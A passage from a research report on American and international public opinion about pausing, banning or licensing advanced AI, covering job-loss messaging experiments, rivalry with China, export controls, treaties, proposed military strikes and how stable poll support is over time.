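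The study also included an experiment in which some workers, before the policy questions, answered questions about technology and jobs that mentioned both good and bad effects. Others answered questions about trade or an unrelated subject, or no extra questions. Answering the technology questions made workers somewhat more supportive of slowing technology down. The effect appeared among workers whom a statistical model, using traits such as education and ideology, predicted would be pessimistic, but not among predicted optimists. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if optimists became worried.

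### Warnings about jobs in general

Messages about widespread job losses have had little effect on support for restrictions. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) describes three early experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. However, those policies would have helped workers adapt without restricting the technology.

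In a later experiment, Zhang and Anil Menon did ask about limiting automation. They told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Taken together, the warnings raised concern about job losses but did not change support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

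UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that in the March 2024 survey, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because it was more believable. People who did not believe the earlier dates had no reason to change their views on policy. With around 600 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

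A much larger experiment did find an effect, though mostly on a vague question. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

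The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and let people choose any number of specific policies. Among people given no statement, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points across the three countries. The table shows its effects in percentage points. Parentheses mark effects that are not significant at the 5% level.

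| Outcome | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | +6.3 | (+2.7) | +10.8 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | +11.5 | +7.0 | +17.3 |
| Tax on firms that use robots | (+3.4) | (−1.4) | (+3.5) |
| Stronger AI regulation or breaking up big technology companies | (+3.0) | (+1.0) | (+2.2) |
| Redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage | +3.6 | (+0.1) | (+2.7) |
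| Education and training | +5.3 | (+1.3) | (+0.3) |

The statement did not significantly increase support for either restrictive policy in any country. Among Americans, it increased support for redistribution and training, the reverse of the pattern among worried workers in Spain. But the American estimates for restrictive policies are nearly as large as the one for redistribution, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

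Fear of job losses may not be the reason for the small rise in support for regulating AI and big technology companies. In the United States, the balanced statement raised support by 5.6 points, more than the pessimistic one did. The pessimistic statement also promised government action, so some people may have wanted intervention because a politician had just recommended it. The pessimistic statement did not make people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs, which suggests they were thinking about workers in general.

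When Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. The US presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime, and the smaller sample made modest differences harder to detect.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. About 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% did. Just over half of those signatures went to the balanced petition, which called for promoting AI and protecting workers, and 36% went to the pessimistic one. Reading the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign.

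### Warnings about a person's own job

Information about people's own work may have a stronger effect. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar jobs that involve mental work. They expected this to raise support for regulation, especially among people who held the kind of job described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly, as expected.

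Knowledge may help people see how a news story applies to them. It also seems to go with more concern in general. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But Heinrich and Witko did not randomly assign knowledge, and people who follow technology differ from others in education and occupation.

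In an unpublished 2025 study, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Golin and Rauh, by contrast, found that telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs changed the levels of taxes and government handouts they preferred, and made them more likely to say they would join a union.

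The type of information may explain the difference. People who watch a video of a machine doing their work see a technology that the government could restrict, while people who are given their probability of unemployment mainly learn that they may need money. No experiment has directly compared the two types of information.

None of these studies asked about a pause on the most powerful AI, and fear of losing a job is a questionable reason to support one. A pause would stop companies from building more capable systems, but employers could keep replacing workers with existing ones. A translator who has already lost clients to software would gain more from limits on its use. Some workers may still support a pause because they fear what the next model could do, or because they don't distinguish between developing AI and using it.

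### Who gets the gains

The CBS News poll found that most Americans suspect AI companies of seeking power and trying to replace workers. But no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people who think AI's profits will go to a few people are more likely to support a pause, a ban or licensing.

The closest evidence comes from the 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians mentioned earlier, which linked seeing AI as a threat to wanting heavy regulation. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that beliefs about AI's winners and losers also predicted a preference for policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes four groups of respondents to the same survey: those who expected AI to enhance workers' abilities, those who expected it to replace workers, skeptics and the uncertain. Those who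 expected replacement were more likely to support automation taxes.

They were also more likely to support immigration restrictions. People who want to protect workers from every kind of competition may both expect AI to replace workers and support rules against it, so a change in their beliefs about AI might not change their views on regulation. The survey also asked about harm to workers and consumers, which is different from asking who keeps the profits. Someone could expect AI to lower prices for everyone and still object if it makes a few people enormously rich.

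Harm to workers may matter more to people than the fortunes of companies. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Heinrich, Archer and Witko ran two linked survey experiments and conclude, in the rest of the title, that workers' fate shapes views on policy. If so, a campaign for restrictions would do better to talk about layoffs than about billionaires.

People who resent an unequal division of the gains may also prefer a larger share to a halt to AI development. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a 2026 poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power. Of these voters, 79% supported making companies share AI's productivity gains with workers through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours, and 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with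 AI to fund unemployment support.

Both policies leave companies free to build more powerful AI. Just as safety guardrails draw voters away from a ban, a credible promise to share the gains could reduce support for a pause among people whose main complaint is inequality. It would also raise C, since these people would lose their share of the gains if AI were stopped. But it would not reassure people who fear losing control of AI. Representative Casar has backed both a proposed tax on AI use to pay for jobs programs and the ban on superintelligence.

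### Whether a restriction seems fair

No published study appears to have measured whether people think a pause, ban or license for AI would spread its costs fairly. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues asked people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about the fairness of a company's decision to automate, not the fairness of restricting AI. A person who thinks it unfair to replace workers with machines might think it just as unfair for a restriction to make patients wait for an AI-designed drug.

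Research on climate policy gives reason to expect that fairness matters. *Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist et al., 2022) combined the results of many earlier studies. Among the strongest predictors of support were people's beliefs that a policy was fair and that it would work.

The same carbon tax can be more or less fair depending on how the government uses the revenue. Suppose the tax costs a household with an income of $30,000 $600 a year and a household with an income of $300,000 $1,500. The poorer household loses 2% of its income and the richer one only 0.5%. If the government divides the $2,100 equally, each household gets $1,050 back, so the poorer one gains $450 overall and the richer one loses $450. Polluting still costs the same, but many people who objected to the tax without the rebate would find it fair with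 one.

The link between fairness and support may be partly circular, because people who like a policy for other reasons tend to call it fair.

Fairness could matter less for a pause on AI than for a carbon tax, because households see a carbon tax in their fuel and heating bills, but few would notice that a new AI product had not been built. The most obvious losers from a pause would be AI companies and their investors. People who distrust the companies may think it fair for them to bear the losses, in which case fairness could increase support for a pause.

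That advantage might not last if opponents pointed out other losers, such as patients, small businesses or workers with AI company shares in their pension funds. Higher prices could be an especially effective argument. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to weigh the effects of AI and offshoring on jobs and prices. Respondents cared at least as much about price changes as about job changes. A voter who supports a pause to protect jobs might therefore oppose it after hearing that it would keep prices high.

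Licensing raises a different fairness problem, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small competitor cannot. Voters who dislike big technology companies may see licensing as protection for those companies. A pause could also favor the leading companies if it let them keep selling their existing models while barring rivals from catching up.

Researchers could measure these effects by describing the same pause to randomly assigned groups and varying only who pays. One group might read that investors would lose $50 billion, and another that consumers would pay $50 billion in higher prices. A third could read that consumers would pay but the government would compensate low-income households. Any difference in support between the first two groups would reflect both concern for fairness and self-interest, since most respondents are consumers. Asking well-off respondents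 about the compensation would help separate the two, because they would not receive it.

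## Rivalry with China and enforcement abroad

If American companies paused AI development and Chinese companies did not, China would gain time to catch up or pull ahead, and many Americans would see that as a drawback.

Rivalry changes two terms in the inequality p × H × r > C. It raises C for anyone who values America's lead over China, and it lowers r because an American pause does nothing about danger from abroad. If American developers cause 60% of the danger from AI and Chinese developers cause the rest, a perfectly enforced American pause removes 60% of the danger, or less if Chinese developers respond by speeding up. A government can raise r by making foreign developers stop too, but harsher ways of doing so, such as a military strike, greatly raise C.

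### Restraint while China carries on

Two polls from 2026 seem to conflict on whether Americans would accept strict limits that China might not share. When the polling firm Change Research made 2,702 registered voters choose in April, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In September, Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults, and 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk, Goddard reports.

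The main difference between the polls is probably what people were asked to give up the lead for. Change Research asked about "stricter rules", which could mean no more than compulsory tests, while Politico asked about slowing down. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between rules and a halt, they preferred rules by a wide margin, so a question about rules should get more support whether or not it mentions China.

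Another result from the Politico poll supports this explanation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 48% agreed AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright. At least 15% of adults therefore saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but did not endorse a pause. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44% and 40%.

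That 48% is well below the 64% to 68% who supported a pause in other polls, including one from the same month. Politico's respondents could apparently endorse AI's benefits instead, an option the other polls didn't include.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds. Swartz gives no percentages, and a "majority" of 53% would be only five points above a "split" in which 48% accepted falling behind.

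#### When China's lead is the stated price

Polls with published figures give a better idea of how much China matters. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers an earlier survey by the same firm. Vigers and Lall report both sides of the Gallup question on safety rules in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters which of two risks was bigger. In or before July 2024, the conservative America's New Majority Project asked about limits on AI, then asked again after raising the threat of Chinese leadership in AI.

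The last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not take a side.

| Poll | Drawback of restraint, or reason for speed | Restraint | Speed or fewer rules | Restraint, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Staying ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 78% |
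| America's New Majority Project, first asked | None mentioned | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | 76% |
| America's New Majority Project, asked again | China leading the world in AI | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Countries like China becoming the leader | 43% | 33% | 57% |

Restraint has more support in every poll in the table, but its lead is much smaller in the last two rows. In those two polls, people had to consider that strict rules might put China in the lead. The Fox News poll also mentioned China, but as a reason to hurry, and a voter could prefer careful development without accepting that China would win. The surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so the table can't show exactly how much of the gap is due to China.

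The New Majority poll provides the best evidence of how China affects support for limits, because it asked the same people twice. Their support fell by 16 points once the poll brought up China. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, by contrast, a short statement opposing a pause made almost no difference. The argument about China therefore looks much stronger than a general warning about lost benefits.

The poll still doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning China. It had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. The pollster also raised the danger of Chinese leadership without also reminding people of the dangers of AI. No published experiment appears to have asked one random group about a pause and another about a pause that China ignores.

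A rival's behavior can also increase support for building a dangerous technology. In Gallup's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. This 14-point rise is similar in size to the 16-point drop in support for limits, but weapons are a special case because people may want them mainly to deter an attack.

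Some poll questions make caution sound like a way to beat rivals. TIME reports that in a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred taking a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters could have chosen it because they feared China. The institute's June 2026 question has a milder form of the same problem, because it described safety review as a check for cyberattacks, bioweapons and threats to infrastructure.

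### How much Americans care about leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 43% said leading the world in AI was extremely or very important, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

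RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents public opinion as closer to the White House's goal of dominance. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, at 72% and 38%.

The two surveys' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. A 6 is only one step above the middle of RAND's scale, so the 72% is best compared with the 77% of Pew's respondents who called leadership at least somewhat important.

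The think tank American Compass wants to end all sales of advanced AI chips to China. In its May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, 32% called winning the AI race very important and 18% called it somewhat important. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. The two "important" shares add up to 50% in the charts that American Compass published, but its summary gives 54%.

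#### People who want both

Many Americans appear to support both US leadership in AI and regulation of it. RAND's figures appear to come from the same survey in which 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. If so, at least half of Americans rated both leadership and oversight at 6 or higher. Change Research likewise found in March 2025 that majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, and that a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

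These preferences conflict only when a policy makes it hard to satisfy both. Compulsory testing might delay American companies by a few weeks per model, and few voters would expect that delay to decide the race with China. A pause of several years is much harder to reconcile with staying ahead. Support for testing should therefore depend less on concern about China than support for a pause does, but no survey has compared the two directly.

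Groups that care less about leading in AI also tend to want more caution. In Pew's survey, 36% of women and 50% of men called leadership extremely or very important, as did 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those 65 and over. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, women and younger voters were the most likely to want careful development. This pattern across groups can't show that individuals want caution because they care less about the race.

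After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI applications rated US leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that many people want America to lead so that it can seize AI's opportunities, and that worry about China comes from broader rivalry. If that is right, telling voters that China has agreed to stop would reassure some of them but leave others feeling that they are missing out on those opportunities.

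Many people also doubt that the United States leads in AI. Pew found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead might see little to lose from a pause, or might feel more urgency to catch up. Pew's published results don't show whether this belief is related to support for restrictions.

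### Chips, cloud computing and model exports

Americans who worry that China won't stop developing dangerous AI might support forcing it to. The mildest way is to deny Chinese developers American technology through export controls. Like other compute restrictions, these controls work through suppliers, so they restrain a foreign laboratory only if it can't buy, smuggle or build what it needs.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 64% of voters supported and 16% opposed export controls that would limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. They had first read that controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to develop their own industries. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats.

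In a more demanding question, American Compass first asked respondents to choose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting sales. Respondents then read about a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the most advanced ones, along with an argument on each side. In the end, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% wanted to sell only less advanced chips, and 9% wanted to sell the most advanced ones. 50% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported a complete ban, which would be stricter than the current licensing of chip sales to China.

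This majority held up against a milder alternative, unlike the one for a ban on more powerful AI. One reason may be that allowing sales of older chips would not satisfy someone who wants to deny China AI, whereas guardrails promise to make AI safe. A sales ban would also hurt chip companies and Chinese buyers, not Americans who use AI. But the two-part format may have increased support for the sales ban, because people who had just chosen to prohibit sales would have had to soften their position to pick the compromise. The question also stated that the United States is "far ahead of China" in AI chips, which makes a sales ban sound effective.

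The only figures on cloud computing come from an older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, probably from May 2024. Of its 1,053 respondents, 61% supported restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud services, 10% opposed it and 30% were unsure. Without such a restriction, a company that can't buy advanced chips can rent time on them from Google or Amazon. In the same survey, 64% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries and 13% did not.

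Of these measures, respondents were most uncertain about restricting cloud access, as might be expected for a technical subject that few people had considered. The questionnaire included a paragraph explaining how Chinese companies could get around chip controls and giving two arguments against the restriction. Many respondents must have formed their opinion from that paragraph alone.

Export controls would do little good if a foreign government could steal the finished model. A related measure would require American developers to protect their models from foreign theft. In June 2026, 70% supported compulsory cybersecurity protections and 14% opposed them.

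#### Denying China AI, or stopping dangerous AI

These majorities are poor evidence of support for a worldwide pause, because people who want America to build superintelligence first and people who want nobody to build it both have good reason to keep chips from China.

American Compass asked people who opposed at least some chip sales which argument they found most compelling. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Another 18% chose China stealing technology and then pushing American companies out, 17% chose the need to build the biggest possible lead, and 21% found none of the arguments good. Danger therefore mattered more to them than winning the race, but the danger argument combined the danger of the technology with that of the Chinese government, so someone could accept it and still be comfortable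 with the same systems in American hands.

When the AI Policy Institute asked about the goals of AI policy, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate, which 17% chose. The result is hard to apply to a worldwide pause because the first option combines two aims that a pause would separate. A pause would keep new AI from America's enemies but give up some of America's advantage.

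It would be better to ask people whether the United States should keep restricting chips if it paused its own AI development, and whether it should lift the restrictions if China agreed to pause. People who care about the danger should answer yes to both, while those who mainly want to beat China would probably reject the whole arrangement.

### Treaties, inspections and sanctions

A treaty could restrain developers in several countries at once, which would raise r without leaving America behind. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, and 26% were opposed. The question included the objection that China and other adversaries would continue without restrictions, so the majority is not simply due to respondents overlooking China.

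Support was nevertheless lower than for any of the institute's other support-or-oppose questions in that survey. Coordination with allies was also part of the supporters' argument. Shared standards with Britain and Japan are much easier to support than a binding treaty with China, because many people would need to trust China before they saw any point in such a treaty.

America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Someone who shares this distrust might expect a treaty to raise C in the inequality without changing r, because America would obey while China cheated.

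Inspections are the usual answer to this problem. Inspectors might visit data centers, count chips and check what companies are training, so that neither government has to take the other's word. None of the polls described here asked about inspections, or about letting foreign inspectors into American data centers in return. The published wording of YouGov's 2023 question to Britons about a treaty does not mention enforcement.

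Other results suggest that Americans are not strongly attached to international rules for their own sake. Balara reported that respondents to the May 2026 Fox News poll were nearly evenly divided between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting alone. Americans in the seven-country experiment also showed no clear preference for international rules.

The political climate has become somewhat more favorable to a deal. In July 2026, 57% of Americans favored friendly cooperation with China, while 40% favored actively limiting its power (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Among Republicans, 63% of those who identify with the MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of the rest wanted cooperation. A treaty might therefore divide Republicans more than Democrats, since both liberal Democrats (72%) and moderate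 and conservative Democrats (64%) favored cooperation.

Sanctions are the next step if a country refuses to sign an agreement or breaks its promises. A government could freeze a laboratory's assets, bar its products or cut off trade with a whole country. There appears to be no published poll on whether Americans would support any of these measures to enforce limits on AI.

In the American Compass survey, by 66% to 12%, respondents wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China at the May summit rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies. Even among the strongest critics of China, who saw it as a rival or adversary and opposed both its investment in America and chip sales to it, 55% wanted more cooperation and 24% wanted more separation. Many people evidently see a chip ban as a narrow exception to trade, not the start of a wider break. They might see sanctions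 on one AI laboratory the same way, but sanctions on the Chinese economy would also raise prices in American shops, which could greatly reduce support for them.

### Military force

In September 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centers to stop China from building artificial general intelligence first, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. No major poll appears to have asked Americans about the idea.

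The only direct evidence comes from two online experiments with liberal and conservative Americans, one with 39 participants and the other with 40. The first asked participants a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the second, participants imagined being the US president and deciding whether to launch a preemptive strike on China after an AI breakthrough. Among conservatives, 90% authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals.

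Those percentages are almost useless as estimates of public opinion. If they come from about ten conservatives and ten liberals, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 55% to nearly 100% for conservatives and from 3% to 56% for liberals. The gap between the groups is large enough to be worth testing again. But the participants were not a representative sample, and giving an order in an imaginary crisis is very different from supporting a real war.

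Neither exercise significantly changed people's views on international cooperation, though with so few participants the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. Views were favorable throughout, with agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaging between 5.6 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Conservatives and liberals gave similar answers on cooperation even after disagreeing about the strike. So a person may prefer a treaty and still be willing to use force if there isn't one.

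#### Avoiding a war with China

Larger surveys on China suggest that a strike would face strong resistance. *How do Americans see China?* (Brookings, 2026) draws on a survey that the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs commissioned, which ran from September 25 to October 5, 2026. The polling company Ipsos collected 1,022 complete responses from its national panel, with a margin of error of 3.1 points (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Survey of American Public Opinion on China*, 2026).

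EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that Americans in both parties considered avoiding military conflict with China very important. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China, while Democrats were divided over whether they were comfortable with China as an equal. Most Democrats also considered cooperation on shared challenges, such as climate change and arms control, very important.

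A strike on data centers would put two popular goals in conflict. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 62% of respondents named avoiding military conflict with China as a top goal and 58% named keeping America's edge in high technology, according to *Pacific Dialogue*, an article in the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review. At least 20% must have named both, but respondents did not have to choose between them.

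Support for defending Taiwan is a rough benchmark for how many Americans would risk war with China. In July 2026, Kafura found that 38% favored using US troops if China invaded the island, down from a peak of 52% in 2021. Support for a preemptive strike on a data center might well be lower, because China would not have attacked first and the United States would not be defending a longtime partner. But people may expect fewer American losses from a single air raid than from sending troops, and someone who expects Chinese AI to threaten every American could see more at stake than in Taiwan.

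#### The comparison with nuclear programs

The nearest analogy in experimental research is a strike on a country trying to build nuclear weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described an unnamed country of this kind to people in the United States and Britain, and asked whether their own armed forces should attack its nuclear sites. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with other traits such as its alliances.

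About half of the American respondents supported a strike when the country was not a democracy, and about four in ten did when it was. The difference was similar in Britain, though support was lower. Tomz and Weeks attributed the difference mainly to two beliefs, that a democracy with nuclear weapons is less threatening and that attacking one is more immoral. Expectations about the downsides of a strike or its chance of success explained little of the difference.

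If the same reasoning applied to AI, support for a strike would depend heavily on how threatening people thought a foreign AI project was, and China's political system would make a strike easier to justify. In the Gallup survey on national security, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, including 43% who thought it very likely.

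The analogy is imperfect in several ways, most of which should make a strike on Chinese AI less popular. China already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate against American cities, while the country in the experiment had not yet built its first bomb. A nuclear weapons site has one obvious purpose, but a data center may store hospital records and host shopping websites alongside AI training, and civilians work there. People have known since 1945 what a nuclear bomb does, but many still doubt that superintelligence is possible, so they may demand much more proof of danger before they accept an attack.

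The experiment also left out fairness, which would be central to enforcing an AI ban. The United States leads the development of the systems it would be bombing China for building. Some Americans would support a strike to preserve their country's lead but have no interest in a pause at home, while others might accept force only after their own government had stopped AI development at home.

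## How durable the support is

A pause of several years, or a treaty with China, would need public support long after the news that inspired it had faded. That support could last in four different senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Stable totals: about the same share of the public is in favor each time pollsters ask.
- Stable individuals: the people who were in favor last time still are.
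- Votes: supporters choose candidates partly because of the issue.
- Resistance: support survives months of organized opposition.

### Asking the same people twice

The most useful study of the first two is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The last column of the table gives the average change among those 1,241 in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

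| View | February–March | June–July | Change among the 1,241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Support new data centers in their area | 21% | 14% | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |

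The small rise in demand for regulation could be due to chance, but the rise in opposition to data centers is too large for that. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Strong opposition went from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed hardly changed.

Data centers had become a contested political issue by then. Protesters were rallying in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Nothing similar had happened with AI regulation in general, so the steady 65% to 68% may partly reflect how little pressure people had felt to reconsider. The question also doesn't name a particular rule, so someone who answers "too little" could want anything from labels on AI images to a ban on superintelligence.

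### How many people changed their answer

The center did not publish how many people changed their answer on regulation, and that number can't be calculated from the totals. Here are three ways the number of people saying "too little" could rise from 65 to 68 in a group of 100.

| Said "too little" | Fewest changes | Estimate | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both times | 65 | 53 | 33 |
| Only the first time | 0 | 12 | 32 |
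| Only the second time | 3 | 15 | 35 |
| Neither time | 32 | 20 | 0 |

The first and last columns are the extremes that the totals allow. The middle column is an estimate from the published confidence interval for the average change, which is wider when many people switch in opposite directions.

Score each person +1 if they moved to "too little", −1 if they moved away from it, and 0 if they stayed put. If u is the share who moved toward it and d the share who moved away, the average score is u − d and its variance is u + d − (u − d)². The interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the average. The survey's design effect, which measures how much precision the weighting costs, is 1.67. This gives

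variance ≈ (0.037 / 1.96)² × 1,241 / 1.67 ≈ 0.265

Since u − d is 0.034, u + d comes to about 0.27, which makes u about 0.15 and d about 0.12.

So roughly 27% of people changed their answer within four months, and about 53% said "too little" both times. The design effect for this question may differ from the survey's overall figure. If it were 1.3, the estimated share who changed their answer would be 34%, and if it were 2, the estimate would be 22%. The share who said "too little" both times would still be between about 50% and 56%, so a consistent majority does seem to favor more regulation, though it is much smaller than 65% or 68%.

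By the same calculation, about 26% of people changed their answer on data centers, with 19% moving into opposition and 7% moving out. People were therefore about as likely to change their answer on regulation as on data centers. The total for regulation stayed level because the changes mostly canceled out, not because people held firmer views.

The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.5 between people's two answers on data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. This is close to the 0.55 that the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports. For regulation, the estimates imply a correlation of about 0.4. Even people's two reports of how often they use AI had a correlation of only 0.66.

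Many of the people who switched answers probably hadn't changed their minds. Someone on the border between "too little" and "about right" can give either answer on a given day, and others answer carelessly. The "too much" answers look especially unreliable, since the calculation suggests that most of the 8% who gave this answer in the spring gave a different one in the summer. Some may have misread the question, because people who expected AI to have a very negative impact were the most likely to say that the government had regulated it too much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's separate report on the first wave, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 12% of them gave that answer, compared with 4% of those who expected a very positive impact.

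The center could settle the matter by publishing a table of each person's two answers. A third wave would help even more, since people who had really changed their minds would tend to give their new answer again.

### Longer trends

Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated several questions after about a year, though with new respondents. The share who wanted more regulation rose only from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026, while opinion of AI worsened by about twice as much. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their daily lives and from 54% to 64% for education. The share who said the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

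Demand for regulation had less room to grow, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The odds of wanting more regulation rose by a factor of about 1.3, while the odds of expecting harm in daily life rose by a factor of about 1.6. As in the experiment with the mock news article, people seem to turn against AI more readily than they come to support government action.

Quinnipiac may also have started measuring at a low point for worry about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the rise in worry since 2025 is mostly a return to its 2023 level.

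Gallup's totals for 2023 and 2026 are nearly identical, but views changed considerably by age. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 30% to 47%. Older adults must have become less negative, by about five points if one adult in five is under 30. If young people keep these views as they age, worry about AI could last longer than the totals suggest. But their opinions have also changed the most, with an 11-point jump in the past year alone.

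Gallup's series does not include a question about regulation. Polls on a pause suggest that support varied much less than the mood did. Support was 58% to 69% in YouGov's 2023 polls, 64% to 67% in 2025, and 68% for the Sanders–Casar proposal in September 2026. The comparison is rough because the questions describe different pauses.

#### Has anyone repeated a question about a pause?

None of the polls described here repeated a question about a pause, ban or license for advanced AI in the same words months later. The AI Policy Institute came closest, with two polls that asked voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation. Support for the ban rose from 48% in January 2025 to 63% in June 2026, while support for no regulation went from 18% to 17%.

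Nearly all of the ban's gain seems to have come from people without a preference, whose share fell from about 34% to 19%. They may have formed an opinion as AI became more prominent. But the institute may have changed the wording or the way it offered "not sure", and in 2026 voters had probably just read about guardrails. Polls by Rethink Priorities and Monmouth University also differed by at least 15 points, though they asked very similar questions three months apart.

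#### The incidents and warnings of 2026

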